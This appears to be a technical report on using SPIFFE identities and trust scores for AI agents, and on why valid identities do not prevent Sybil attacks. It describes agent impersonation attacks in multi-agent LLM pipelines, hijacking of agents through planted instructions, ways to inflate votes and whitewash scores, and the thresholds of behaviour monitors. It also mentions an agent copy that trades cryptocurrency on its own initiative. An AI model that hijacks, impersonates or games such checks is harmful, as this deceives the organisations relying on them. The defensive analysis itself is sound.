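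The claims reader can now make its first request, to the service that stores customers' policies. The two connect by mutual TLS, a version of the encryption used for secure websites. Both sides present a certificate and prove that they hold the matching private key. Each side checks that the other's certificate is current and that its signature leads back to the insurer's root keys. SPIFFE's *X509-SVID* specification also requires that the certificate contain exactly one SPIFFE ID and not be allowed to sign other certificates.

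Each side must also check that the name is the one it expected. The insurer's canteen-menu service may have a valid SVID too, but the claims reader should not send it medical records. The connection also does not establish whether the claims reader may see a given policy. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (Segat, 2026) points out that SPIFFE handles only authentication, meaning proof of identity. Permissions need a separate system.

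SVIDs can also be short text tokens called JWTs, which are useful when a proxy between two workloads prevents a direct mutual TLS connection. Anyone who intercepts a token can present it as their own until it expires, so SPIFFE recommends certificates wherever possible. Tokens last five minutes by default.

### Agents from another organisation

Suppose the claims reader needs a repair estimate from an agent run by a chain of garages, whose trust domain is `garages.example`. Both agents have SVIDs, but neither can check the other's, because each has only its own organisation's root keys. SPIFFE solves this through federation, in which each organisation publishes its public keys in a file called a bundle, downloads the other's bundle and distributes it to its own workloads. Neither organisation shares its private signing keys, and the claims reader keeps the same SPIFFE ID when it talks to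 the garages' agent.

Federation works in one direction at a time. If only the insurer downloads the other company's bundle, it can verify the garages' agents, but the garages can't verify the insurer's. Mutual TLS between the two companies therefore requires both downloads. Either company can end the arrangement by deleting the other's bundle and having its own workloads stop using it.

SPIFFE's federation specification forbids combining bundles from different trust domains into one pool. If the insurer did so, the garages' authority could sign a certificate for `spiffe://insurer.example/claims/reader`, and the insurer's policy service would accept it. Workloads must check each SVID only against the keys of the trust domain it names. A bundle does not contain the name of its trust domain, so an administrator has to record which domain each bundle belongs to.

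Software must not guess a bundle's trust domain name from the web address the bundle came from. In the specification's example, Alice is a customer of a web host and publishes her bundle on a page of the host's website. The host has its own trust domain, named after that website. If Bob's system assumes that any bundle from the website belongs to the host's trust domain, Alice can impersonate the host.

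The first download matters most because no central registry assigns trust domain names, so a stranger could set up a second trust domain called `garages.example`. The insurer would reject the stranger's certificates if it already had the real garages' keys, but would accept them all if it had downloaded the stranger's bundle by mistake. One of the two download methods relies on the same public certificates as secure websites, so the companies don't need to exchange keys beforehand. The other uses SPIFFE certificates, so the insurer must first get a valid bundle some other way. After the first download, each company checks for new keys, typically every few minutes.

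Federation extends trust to a whole domain, as Segat notes. The insurer can choose to accept only one SPIFFE ID from the garages, but the garages still decide which process receives it. SPIRE checks a workload on the machine where it runs, so the insurer can't repeat the checks from outside. SPIFFE's core specification warns about a similar problem with extra information in an SVID. If a partner uses its SVID to state that a customer has logged in, a corrupt or compromised partner could state this about any customer.

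These arrangements suit companies that already know each other. An agent on the open internet may receive an SVID from a domain its owner has never heard of, and there is no standard way to find the keys to check it. *WIMSE Trust Domain Discovery* (2026), a draft proposal to the internet standards body IETF, would provide one. By design, it would establish only which keys belong to a domain name, not whether anyone should trust the domain.

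### What the verifier learns

When the policy service accepts the claims reader's certificate, it has verified that the process at the other end holds a private key and that the authority for `insurer.example` certified this key under the name `claims/reader`. If the insurer's machines and SPIRE software are working as intended, SPIRE gave the key to a process that matched the rules for that name.

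The SPIRE server signs the certificate without examining the process, and relies on the SPIRE agent to give the key only to a process that matches. The insurer can also authorise another program to collect SVIDs for workloads that the SPIRE agent can't check directly. According to SPIFFE's documentation, such a delegate can impersonate every workload whose SVIDs it obtains. In one version, the delegate reports the workload's properties and the SPIRE agent does no further checks. In a newer, experimental interface, the SPIRE agent checks the properties itself.

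The certificate contains the name but not the selectors a program must match to get it. An engineer at the insurer can look these up, but the garages can't tell whether `claims/reader` requires an exact container image or just membership of a Unix group. The selectors also describe how a program was started, so if the claims reader later read a document containing hidden instructions and followed them, it would still have a valid SVID.

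A SPIFFE ID can also cover any number of agent instances. If the insurer starts ten copies of the claims reader, all ten match the same entry and get the same name, and copies on the same machine can receive the same certificate and key. Conversely, an administrator can register as many names as they like, so valid SVIDs alone can't rule out a Sybil attack.

### Which attacks this stops

SPIFFE is most useful against impersonation, such as the kind that Moltbook's exposed access tokens allowed. An attacker who copied the claims reader's private key could still impersonate it, but only until the certificate expired, which under the default settings would be at most an hour later.

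Many multi-agent systems don't check agents' identities at all. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes pipelines that identify an agent only by its position in the workflow. If a coordinator sends a task to the researcher's position, it accepts whatever replies as the researcher. The risk is greatest when the coordinator retries a failed request, because nothing confirms that the same process answers the second time.

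Bappy and colleagues examined 147 recorded runs from TRAIL, a collection in which people had labelled 836 errors, and found this weakness in 77 runs (52.4%). The runs came from ordinary benchmark tasks with no adversary, so the researchers counted errors that an attacker could have exploited rather than actual attacks. In 45 runs, for example, an agent repeated a failed tool call without verifying that it had reached the same endpoint.

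The 52.4% is also a poor estimate of how often one agent could replace another. The weakness appeared in 83.9% of the runs on software-repair tasks and 44.0% of those on general research questions. But the software-repair runs used a single agent, so no agent could replace another, and the weakness was presumably in the agent's calls to its tools.

In a separate experiment, Bappy and colleagues did carry out attacks, on a simulated pipeline of ten agents. An impostor replaced one agent or, in the most severe version, two of three agents working in parallel. Later agents accepted the false content and passed it on 76% to 78% of the time, depending on the language model. This attack reduced the accuracy of the final answers less than the other attacks did, because reviewing agents caught some of the false content. The models were GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, all well behind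 the best available now. A stronger model might notice more false content, but it still couldn't tell from a well-written message which process sent it.

Bappy and colleagues call this a Sybil attack, but it is mostly impersonation, since the attacker takes over other agents' positions instead of adding new ones. SPIFFE is well suited to preventing it. The coordinator would accept a reply only over a connection from the researcher's SPIFFE ID, and an impostor on another machine wouldn't have the private key for that ID. A retry over a new connection would repeat the check. Bappy and colleagues recommend such cryptographic checks but did not test a pipeline that had them, so the argument for SPIFFE here is based on how mutual TLS works.

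An impostor that ran on the right machine and matched the selectors would still get a valid SVID. Each agent would also need to run as a separate process, because SPIRE checks processes. If all ten agents ran inside one program, they would share whatever identities SPIRE gave that program.

SPIFFE also would not stop an attacker who plants instructions in material that a legitimate agent reads, because the resulting messages come from that agent. Bappy and colleagues found openings for this attack in 102 of the 147 runs, more runs than for impersonation.

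### Use of SPIFFE for AI agents

AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds infrastructure for AI agents to find and work with one another, uses SPIFFE in its Directory. Organisations can run their own copy of the Directory and connect it to the public network. AGNTCY's *Federation Bundle Profiles* explains how their SPIRE servers exchange bundles, using either of the two download methods in the SPIFFE standard. The project's troubleshooting guide includes commands for fetching an SVID and for checking the exchange with the Directory's production trust domain.

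This is good evidence that the Directory supports SPIFFE, but it doesn't show how many organisations have connected to the Directory. The instructions cover the Directory's servers and the programs that connect to them, so an agent could be listed in such a directory without having its own SVID.

Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents from different organisations communicate, does not require SPIFFE. According to Segat, it has no identity system of its own. Each agent publishes a signed card listing the login methods it accepts. These can include mutual TLS, so two companies that already use SPIFFE could authenticate their agents with SVIDs. They would still have to arrange federation and permissions themselves.

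Segat compared SPIRE with other identity systems as a basis for unplanned contact between organisations, including between their AI agents, and judged it the most promising. Segat proposed three additions: a way to exchange a foreign SVID for a token with limited permissions, a way to check a workload on another organisation's machine, and a shared ledger that records the members of a federation and their keys. Nobody has yet built the whole design.

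## Why does a valid workload identity not rule out a Sybil attack?

Inside a single organisation, SPIFFE can come close to ruling out a Sybil attack, because the organisation's SPIRE server can act as the central authority that the strangers in Douceur's paper lacked. If the insurer has five agents vote on whether a claim looks fraudulent, an outsider can't add a sixth, because the server won't sign a certificate for it.

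This protection depends on three conditions. First, the insurer must control who can register new names. If a script approves every employee's request, one employee can create twenty claims reviewers. Second, the SPIRE server that issues certificates must be secure, because an intruder who controls it can sign a certificate for any name in the trust domain. Third, the insurer must set and enforce its own rule for how many voting agents each owner gets, such as one per department, because SPIFFE has no such rule.

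The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, let any program register with a server, receive credentials and log in correctly with them. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) warns that this uncontrolled registration creates large numbers of anonymous clients, with no link to a developer, a company or anyone else who could answer for them.

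Many companies would struggle to meet the conditions even for their own agents. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, which are passwords for software. A company whose agents all use one key can't tell from its logs how many of them took part in a vote. On average, the organisations surveyed actively monitored or secured 47.1% of their agents.

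### What a valid identity covers

A valid SPIFFE ID does not rule out a Sybil attack because one owner can run many workloads, each with its own ID. *Workload Identifier* (Rosomakho and Salowey, 2026), a draft internet standard for names of this kind, defines an identifier that is unique to a workload within one trust domain, but the definition does not limit how many workloads an owner may run.

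According to HashiCorp's *SPIFFE securing the identity of agentic AI and non-human actors*, a SPIFFE ID proves an agent's "origin, capabilities, and trust level". The ID does prove origin, if that means the trust domain that issued the name. An administrator could also write an agent's capabilities into the name, but the certificate would prove only that the administrator had written them there. SPIFFE doesn't measure how trustworthy an agent is. Its designers built it for authentication, and it doesn't guarantee that different names have different owners.

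A vote among agents relies on four properties, and a valid SVID is evidence for only one of them:

| Property | Meaning | Does a valid SVID show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic | The issuer gave this name to the process using it | Yes, if the issuer and the machine are secure |
| Unique | No other voter has the same owner | No |
| Independent | The voters don't tend to make the same mistakes | No |
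| Well-behaved | The agent is doing what its principal wants | No |

A group of agents can have any combination of these properties. If eight freight companies each run an agent on the same model, every agent has a different owner, but their votes aren't independent. Two agents owned by one person might use different models and evidence, and so make quite different mistakes, but they would still give that person two votes.

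### A vote among four companies

Suppose four garage chains federate their trust domains so their agents can vote on whether a parts supplier is selling counterfeits. Three chains run five agents each, and the fourth runs 40. All 55 agents have valid SVIDs.

If every agent has a vote, the fourth chain holds 40 of the 55 votes. A simple majority needs 28 votes and a two-thirds majority needs 37, so the fourth chain can decide either on its own. It may have done nothing wrong, since a larger company could well need more agents. But it could also have created 35 of its 40 agents the night before. Its own administrator decides how many names to register, and the other chains agreed to accept SVIDs from the whole domain.

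The obvious remedy is to give each domain one vote. The fourth chain then has one vote in four whether it runs 40 agents or 4,000, and the other three can pass a proposal without it under either rule.

Opening new domains does help. The table shows what happens if the fourth chain secretly sets up more of them while the three honest chains keep one each:

| How the group counts | Fourth chain's votes | Simple majority | More than two thirds |
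|---|---|---|---|
| per agent | 40 of 55 | it can capture | it can capture |
| per domain, with 1 domain | 1 of 4 | it loses | it loses |
| per domain, with 2 domains | 2 of 5 | it loses | it can block |
| per domain, with 4 domains | 4 of 7 | it can capture | it can block |
| per domain, with 7 domains | 7 of 10 | it can capture | it can capture |

The fourth chain could spread its 40 agents over the seven domains, five or six to each, so that all ten domains in the federation would look about the same size. Counting by domain also reduces the number of identities an attacker needs. The attacker needed 16 agents to outvote 15 honest agents, but it needs only four domains to outvote three honest domains. The change is worthwhile only if domains are much harder to obtain than agents.

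Tying trust domains to domain names doesn't make trust domains much harder to obtain. IETF's *WIMSE Architecture* (2024), an early draft on workload identity, stated that a trust domain was meant to be a domain name registered to the organisation behind it, but that this might not always be the case. By October 2024 the draft recommended a domain name associated with the organisation. Even under a strict requirement, an attacker would only have to buy a domain name, typically for a few dollars a year, and run another SPIRE server.

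Admission is a better barrier because administrators at the existing members have to fetch a new domain's keys and configure their systems to accept them before it can vote. This gives them a chance to check who owns the domain, for example by looking up the company's directors or telephoning its office. The manual setup is slow, and Segat wants to make it unnecessary. One of Segat's requirements for future federations, which could potentially have millions of participants, is that workloads in two domains can communicate without either domain having configured anything for the other.

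In Segat's proposed design, members would admit newcomers through a shared process. The federation's ledger would show which domains are members but not which of them share an owner. If members voted on admissions, an attacker with enough domains could vote in more. In the most automated version Segat describes, an agent could configure its company's systems to trust a federation the company had never dealt with. No person would then be there to notice if ten new members had the same owner.

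Counting by domain can also give honest participants too little weight. If a hosting company runs agents for 1,000 small businesses under its own trust domain, those businesses share one vote. An honest developer with no trust domain gets none. Otsuka and colleagues argue more generally that strict identity requirements filter agents by their owners' resources instead of their trustworthiness. A well-funded attacker can afford a SPIRE server more easily than a hobbyist can.

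### Copies with one name or many

A group that counts names also has to decide how to count copies. The same IETF draft that defines workload identifiers allows a name to refer to a single running instance or to a workload made up of several, and each trust domain decides which.

*Agent Identity and Access Management*, an article from the software company Solo.io, gives the example of a bank that runs four copies of a trading agent on Kubernetes under one service account. In the usual setup, SPIFFE IDs come from service accounts, so all four copies get the same ID.

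If the other participants count each message as a vote, the four copies can vote four times under that name. Otsuka and colleagues describe hundreds of instances presenting one credential to inflate the numbers in a vote or a reputation system. Counting each name once would stop this attack. But if each copy works for a different client of the bank, the four clients then share a single vote, and whichever copy replies first may cast it.

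The bank could give each copy its own name, such as one ending in `/instance/001` or `/instance/002`. The Solo.io article recommends this because copies of an agent don't stay alike. In its example, one copy starts buying cryptocurrency at 3 a.m. after learning from unusual market patterns, while three others with the same code don't. Separate names would help an auditor find out which copy made the trades, but they would also give the bank four votes. It could get forty by changing the number of copies in a configuration file.

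A naming scheme could serve both purposes if participants ignored the instance number and counted only the part of the name before it. This works inside the bank, but a dishonest issuer can defeat it by giving each copy a completely different name, because outsiders can't check what the names in another trust domain refer to.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) requires every agent to have exactly one identifier. This rule does not prevent Sybil attacks, because it does not limit how many agents one operator can have. An operator with 1,000 agents complies fully if each agent has exactly one identifier.

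Hardware can partly limit copying. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that can prove to outsiders which code it is running. Otsuka and colleagues write that tying a credential to one such area makes an agent more expensive to clone, but an operator can still set up the same agent on many machines. They say more research is needed on a lightweight defence against Sybil attacks that doesn't require proof of personhood.

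Counting too few agents can also be a problem. At the IETF's July 2026 meeting, Karthik Rampalli described systems in which an orchestrator, an agent that hands out work to others, lets its sub-agents use its own credentials. Every request then appears to come from the orchestrator, so a service that receives twenty requests can't tell whether they came from one agent or twenty, or which agent to block if one misbehaves.

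### Valid credentials after a hijacking

An attacker can also gain votes without registering anything, by hijacking other people's agents with planted instructions. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a hijacked agent's credentials remain valid. Its signature is correct and its model is the registered one, so it passes every cryptographic check.

Short-lived certificates don't help against a hijacked agent. It is still the same process on the same machine, so SPIRE keeps renewing its certificate for as long as it runs.

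Suppose each of the four garage chains decides its single vote by a majority of its own agents. A dishonest fourth chain would need the votes of two other chains to reach three out of four. It could get them by hijacking three of the five agents at each, six in all. One malicious document might hijack all six if they all read it, particularly if they run on the same model.

Kasselman and colleagues require that the language model inside an agent never has access to the agent's credentials, so that planted instructions can't make it reveal them. In *Re: Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth*, Bu (2026) suggested going further and placing the keys behind a separate component that can refuse the model's requests. This would stop a hijacked claims reader from making an unauthorised payment, for example. It wouldn't stop a false vote, because the agent is allowed to vote and the component can't check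 whether its answer is honest.

Kasselman and colleagues also recommend that services subscribe to security alerts and withdraw an agent's access when an alert arrives. This can shorten an attack considerably, but only once someone has noticed the attack.

An agent's behaviour can change while its identity stays the same, even without an attacker. Its next action depends on its instructions, its memory and whatever it has just read, as well as the code that SPIRE checks. Otsuka and colleagues say that current methods authenticate "the *container* of identity" and not the content of the agent, and South notes that an agent's behaviour matters as well as what it is.

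South suggests adding details such as the model and its version to the credential, so that a service can be more careful with some agents than with others. Otsuka and colleagues mention a stricter proposal that includes a fingerprint of the model and software in the agent's identity document, so the identity becomes invalid if either changes. These measures would reveal a swapped model but not misleading information in the agent's memory. They also do little to help a service count independent agents, because a thousand copies of an agent all have the same fingerprint.

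### The debate over treating agents as workloads

Kasselman and colleagues, whose employers include Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, argue that an AI agent is a workload and should use existing identity standards. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account of how the proposal came about, calls the underlying problem "an assembly gap". It says that SPIFFE and related standards already work at very large scale, and that people keep inventing agent-specific replacements because nobody has explained how to combine the existing parts. Otsuka and colleagues partly agree, rating SPIFFE and the IETF's related work as the most mature way to authenticate agents.

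South is more doubtful about agents that work across companies, because one company cannot see the machines on which another's SPIRE software makes its checks. Federation answers only part of this objection, because it lets companies verify each other's certificates but does not show them the checks behind those certificates or how many agents one owner has registered.

Yaron Sheffer, whose review Bu was answering, supported the proposal but objected that it suits agents a company builds and runs itself much better than those it buys or rents. Renting agents can therefore leave a company open to a Sybil attack. Suppose the insurer rents fraud-checking agents from three vendors and accepts the majority verdict. If two of the vendors resell the same supplier's service, that supplier controls two of the three votes. Even if the insurer issues all three agents its own SPIFFE IDs, it won't learn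 who controls them.

At a June 2026 meeting of the IETF's workload identity group, co-chair Justin Richer asked what it looks like "when your agent looks like a workload" (minutes in IETF, *WIMSE Interim*, 2026). When the question came up again in July, one participant said that the proposal confused different definitions. Another doubted that all agents are workloads, citing software that has only a client name and a password. Most speakers were in favour, and by September the group had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues as a basis for further work.

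Adoption doesn't settle how to count agents. In an early version of the draft, the security section was a placeholder that read "TODO Security". The July version refers readers to the security advice in the standards it combines and sets no limit on the number of agents per owner.

The draft does let services count users, which is better than counting agents. When an agent acts for a user, its access token names both of them, so a service could allow one vote per user. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) describes a similar combination, in which SPIFFE identifies the agent and a separate token exchange passes on the user's authority. A count of users is only as reliable as the process that created their accounts, so some proposals tie each agent to a verified owner.

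### Is SPIFFE too slow for short-lived agents?

In *AIP*, a proposal for a different identity protocol, Prakash (2026) argues that certificates take too long to issue for agents that exist only briefly. For example, an orchestrator may create a sub-agent for one search and discard it seconds later. Prakash accepts that SPIFFE gives stronger guarantees for stable workloads inside a Kubernetes cluster.

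Supporters of SPIFFE say almost the opposite. Segat describes SPIRE as a solution for short-lived workloads that start and stop automatically. The *SPIFFE/SPIRE* documentation for PRECINCT, a project that gives every agent a SPIFFE identity, says the standard suits programs that start and finish within seconds. Kasselman and colleagues call SPIFFE a proven way to supply short-lived credentials. Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block uses SPIFFE in production as part of a larger identity system.

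Prakash didn't measure how long SPIRE takes, and the benchmarks in *AIP* mainly compare the new protocol with no authentication. But those benchmarks suggest that speed matters less than Prakash implies. When one agent delegated a task to another, the exchange took an average of 2.75 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model. If issuing a certificate had added a tenth of a second, the task would have taken about 4% longer.

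The delay probably depends on whether the agent needs a new name. Another copy of the claims reader can get a certificate almost at once, because its name is already registered. An orchestrator that gives each sub-agent a new name has to register that name first and wait for the entry to reach the right machine. Prakash's other complaint, that SPIRE needs dedicated infrastructure, is more convincing, because a student with one agent on a laptop is unlikely to set up a server to certify it.

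Prakash's alternative lets the orchestrator create a key pair for the sub-agent and sign a token that gives it some of the orchestrator's permissions for a few minutes. Nobody has to register anything. The delegation step took about half a millisecond in Prakash's test, so one orchestrator could in principle create around 2,000 sub-agents a second.

The protocol limits how many times agents can pass a task down the chain, but not how many sub-agents one orchestrator can have. Its spending limits apply to each token separately, so an orchestrator with a $5 limit could create 40 sub-agents with $5 limits, which could spend $200 in total unless other software kept track of the sum. The tokens record the whole chain of delegation, so a service could trace all 40 back to the same source and count them once, but an owner with ten domain names could still start ten separate chains.

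Prakash tested the protocol against 600 attempted attacks of six types, including forged tokens and sub-agents that claimed extra permissions, and the protocol rejected them all. None of the six types involved many valid agents with a single owner. Prakash says the protocol doesn't prevent collusion between agents that stay within their permissions.

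## How are trust scores computed and combined with identity?

The insurer can use a valid SVID to identify which agent sent a request, but not to learn how that agent has behaved. Trust scores are meant to supply that history.

Suppose the garages' agent for writing repair estimates asks the insurer for photographs of a damaged car. A system that combines identity with trust scores would handle the request in five steps:

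1. The insurer's service checks the agent's certificate and reads its name, `spiffe://garages.example/estimator`.
2. It looks up the record it keeps under that name, which might list 200 earlier requests, three of which broke a rule.
3. It computes a score from the record.
4. It compares the score with the threshold for the requested action. Viewing photographs might need a score of 500, and approving a payment 900.
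5. It adds the outcome to the record, which changes the score for the next request.

### Why a score needs a stable identity

The lookup works only if the agent keeps the same name across requests. Storing the estimator's record under its SPIFFE ID, rather than under a particular certificate, keeps the record from starting again each time the certificate is renewed, which happens twice an hour.

Some naming practices make scores much less useful. If an orchestrator gives every sub-agent a new name, each sub-agent starts with an empty record, and a service can score only the orchestrator. If ten copies of the estimator share one name, they share one record. If an attacker hijacks one copy, the service must either keep trusting it or stop trusting the other nine.

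A name must also be hard to replace. If new agents start at 500, an agent whose score has fallen to 300 gains 200 points by whitewashing, which means abandoning its name and registering under a new one.

### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

In April 2026, Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* announced one of the most detailed public designs of this kind. The open-source toolkit checks what agents try to do and blocks actions that break an organisation's rules. It reached version 4.1.0 on 9 June, according to Microsoft's release notes, but is still labelled a public preview on the package page for its Rust edition, *agentmesh 4.0.0*.

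The toolkit's trust scores belong to a component called AgentMesh. Its draft specification, Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), defines a score as a whole number from 0 to 1000 and gives new agents 500. The score is a weighted average of five dimensions. Microsoft's *Tutorial 17 — Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring* explains what feeds each one. The last two columns of the table show invented values for the estimator:

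| Dimension | What it is based on | Weight | Estimator's value | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | whether its actions follow the rules | 0.25 | 900 | 225 |
| Resource efficiency | whether it stays within its computing budget | 0.15 | 600 | 90 |
| Output quality | whether recipients accept its work | 0.20 | 800 | 160 |
| Security posture | whether it stays within its permitted boundaries | 0.25 | 700 | 175 |
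| Collaboration health | how often its checks with other agents succeed | 0.15 | 500 | 75 |
| Total | | 1.00 | | 725 |

Each event sends a signal between 0 (bad) and 1 (good) to a dimension. AgentMesh then updates that dimension with a moving average, which by default gives the new signal a weight of 0.1. On a scale of 0 to 1000, this is

new value = 0.9 × old value + 0.1 × 1000 × signal.

A completed task sends a signal of 1 to both policy compliance and output quality. A failed task sends a 0 to output quality only, because the agent may have followed every rule and still failed.

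If the estimator tries to send data to a forbidden address, its security posture drops from 700 to 630 and its total from 725 to about 708. A second attempt lowers the total to 692. Completing two tasks then raises it to 704, although neither task involved security.

This happens because a high score in one dimension can make up for a low score in another. An agent with a security posture of 0 and perfect values elsewhere would score 750. The total alone would not reveal the low security posture, though the toolkit's other controls could still stop the agent.

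A new agent can also improve its score quickly. If all five dimensions start at 500 and only completed tasks change them, its score after *n* tasks is

725 − 225 × 0.9^*n*.

The trust score reaches 700 after 21 completed tasks, which a busy agent could finish in a few minutes if the tasks are small. Completed tasks alone can't raise the score above 725, because they don't affect its other three dimensions.

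### From a score to a decision

AgentMesh sorts scores into five tiers, which determine how freely other agents will communicate with an agent by default:

| Tier | Score | Communication with other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Verified partner | 900 or more | full |
| Trusted | 700 to 899 | full |
| Standard | 500 to 699 | restricted |
| Probationary | 300 to 499 | denied |
| Untrusted | below 300 | denied |

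Before two agents work together, one sends the other a random challenge to sign with its private key. The specification calls this exchange a handshake. The agent that sent the challenge must then check, in this order, that:

1. the reply refers to the right challenge;
2. the challenge, which lasts 30 seconds, has not expired;
3. the reply comes from the expected agent;
4. the registry lists that agent as active;
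5. the signature is valid under the agent's registered public key;
6. the public key in the reply matches the registered one;
7. the agent's score in the registry meets the threshold, 700 by default;
8. the registry lists every capability that the request needs.

The reply can include the agent's own report of its score, but the checker must use the registry's figure. The estimator passes with a score of 725, provided it has the right capabilities, but with 692 it fails the seventh check even though its identity is valid. However, an agent that checked just before the estimator's score fell can rely on the saved result for up to 15 minutes, unless it asks for a fresh check.

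A new agent fails too, because it starts at 500. It must first build a record by doing work that requires a lower score. For example, the toolkit's server for MCP tools has a default minimum of 500, according to Microsoft's guide to the server.

An organisation can also set a different threshold for each action. Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide* suggests the following values, among others:

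| Action | General business | Regulated industry | Estimator at 725 |
|---|---|---|---|
| write data | 500 | 600 | allowed in both |
| send email | 600 | 700 | allowed in both |
| deploy software | 700 | 800 | allowed only in general business |
| delegate to another organisation | 800 | 900 | refused in both |

Trust doesn't pass from one agent to another. If the insurer's agent trusts the estimator, and the estimator trusts a parts supplier's agent, the insurer's agent must still carry out its own handshake with the supplier's agent, though it may lower its threshold if a trusted authority has endorsed that agent.

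Blame does spread, however, under the companion specification, Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026), which deducts points from an offender and from agents up to two steps away that have dealt with it. In the tutorial's example, the offender loses 50 points for a medium-severity violation and its partner loses 7.5. The offender's penalty is much harsher than under the moving average, where the estimator lost about 17 points for its first violation.

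### Decay, quarantine and sudden changes

An idle agent also loses, by default, two points for every hour since its last positive signal, down to a minimum of 100. If the estimator stopped work at six in the evening with a score of 725, it would fall below 700 at about half past six the next morning, and other agents would refuse to deal with it when the garage opened. A new agent that did nothing for just over four days would fall below 300, where AgentMesh revokes an agent's credentials by default.

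AgentMesh handles sudden misbehaviour separately, by quarantining the agent, which blocks all its actions. Three patterns trigger a quarantine by default: more than 100 tool calls in a minute, 20 failed calls in a row, or 10 attempts to use a capability the agent doesn't have. The quarantine ends automatically after 15 minutes. It doesn't change the agent's score unless the developer connects the two systems, as shown in the tutorial.

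A further check compares an agent's actions in the past hour with its actions over the past 30 days. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution differs from another:

*D* = Σ *p*(*a*) ln(*p*(*a*)/*q*(*a*)),

where *p*(*a*) is the share of action *a* in the past hour and *q*(*a*) is its share in the longer period. *D* is zero if the two are identical, and AgentMesh raises an alert if it exceeds 0.5. Suppose the estimator normally spends half its actions on photographs and half on looking up prices. An hour with an 80/20 split gives a *D* of about 0.19 and no alert, while an hour spent only on photographs gives 0.69 and an alert. The cause could be a hijacking, or it could be a hailstorm that damaged a lot of cars.

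### Where SPIFFE fits in

AgentMesh attaches its trust scores to decentralised identifiers (DIDs) rather than SPIFFE IDs. An agent's software generates its DID and ties it to a key pair. Each DID consists of `did:mesh:` followed by a string of letters and digits. Microsoft's two specifications differ on how to generate that string. The coordination document derives it from the agent's public key, while the identity document uses a random number.

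A random name is better suited to scoring because an agent can keep the same name and record when it replaces its keys, by default every 24 hours. To prove that the new key belongs to the same agent, it uses the old key to sign a message containing both keys.

The identity document describes a SPIFFE certificate (SVID) that also records the agent's DID, so a service can use the certificate to find the agent's score. Mutual TLS then secures the connection, and the handshake checks the agent's score and capabilities. The coordination document recommends using SPIFFE with AgentMesh but doesn't require it, so an organisation can use AgentMesh's scores without SPIFFE.

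The connection to SPIFFE was unfinished in at least one release. According to the package page for version 3.0.1 of Microsoft's *AgentMesh*, a SPIFFE module exists but "real SPIRE agent integration is stubbed", meaning that placeholder code stands in for it. Microsoft's release notes up to version 4.1.0 don't announce a working replacement. The toolkit is therefore good evidence that SPIFFE and trust scores can be combined in a design, but not that anyone runs the combination at scale.

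### Does an agent need a human sponsor?

Every agent in AgentMesh must have a sponsor, a person who is accountable for it. But the identity specification requires only an email address for the sponsor, and the only required check is that the address contains an @ sign. A separate field records whether anyone has verified the sponsor, and it is "false" by default. The specification recommends, but doesn't require, verification before an agent's score rises above the standard tier. Making verification optional falls short of one of the specification's own design principles, that accountability should lead back to "a verified person".

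The registry can list all agents with the same sponsor, which would help a service recognise that they belong together. However, one person can use many email addresses, and the specification does not limit how many agents a sponsor may have.

Under the heading "Sybil resistance", the specification relies mainly on score limits for sub-agents. An agent can set a limit for each sub-agent it creates, which can't exceed the agent's own limit. This stops an agent from escaping its limit by creating sub-agents, but it doesn't restrict how many it creates or affect agents that the same owner registers separately.

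Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* concentrates on impersonation. Its threats to agent identity include spoofing, replayed messages and forged credentials, but it doesn't mention an owner who registers many valid agents. The toolkit's version 4.0.0 security fixes covered what Microsoft calls "unknown-DID auto-trust" in its release notes, which suggests that earlier versions could automatically trust unknown agents.

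### Documents that disagree

The calibration guide describes a noticeably different scoring system from the specifications:

| | Specifications | Calibration guide |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | five | four: compliance, task success, behaviour, identity |
| Weights | 0.25, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.35, 0.25, 0.25, 0.15 |
| Starting score | 500 | 600 with a verified sponsor, 450 with none |
| Loss when idle | 2 points an hour | none for a week, then 2 points a day |
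| Fastest rise | no limit given | 50 points a day |

The differences affect how much protection a score offers. Under the specifications, a new agent could reach the trusted tier after 21 tasks, but under the guide it would have to wait at least seven days for any promotion. The estimator's quiet night also wouldn't lower its score under the guide, because an agent loses nothing in its first idle week.

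The tutorial has another inconsistency: it starts the standard tier at 400 instead of 500. Organisations using the toolkit should therefore check which rules their version follows before setting a threshold.

The guide is also the only one of these documents to include identity in the score, though it gives identity little weight. Identity counts for 15% of the total, and an unverified sponsor lowers that part by 100 points, so the agent loses 15 points out of 1000. An agent with an otherwise perfect record would still score 985, well inside the "verified partner" tier.

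### A design that keeps identity and behaviour apart

Hood (2026), in *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification*, proposes giving each agent both a tier, which shows how well its identity has been verified, and a separate score from 0.0 to 1.0, which reflects its behaviour. Under the proposal, services must not treat one as a substitute for the other. AGTP is a proposed protocol for communication between agents. Hood submitted this part to the IETF as an individual draft, so it has no formal standing there.

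Tier 1 is for agents with a verified identity. An agent can qualify in three ways: its owner proves control of a domain name, a public log includes the agent's registration, or its owner proves control of both a domain name and a blockchain address. Tier 2 is for agents with a stated but unproven organisation, and tier 3 is for experiments.

Because of this separation, a tier 2 agent might have a score of 0.85 and a tier 1 agent only 0.30. Without a further certificate, the tier 2 agent may only search documents and other stored knowledge, however well it has behaved. In Microsoft's guide, by contrast, good behaviour can almost entirely make up for an unverified sponsor.

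Hood's separation is incomplete because one suggested input to the score, "provenance", includes how the agent's identity was verified. The tier also doesn't show that agents have different owners. One company could register a thousand agents under a single domain name, and the public log doesn't require a domain name.

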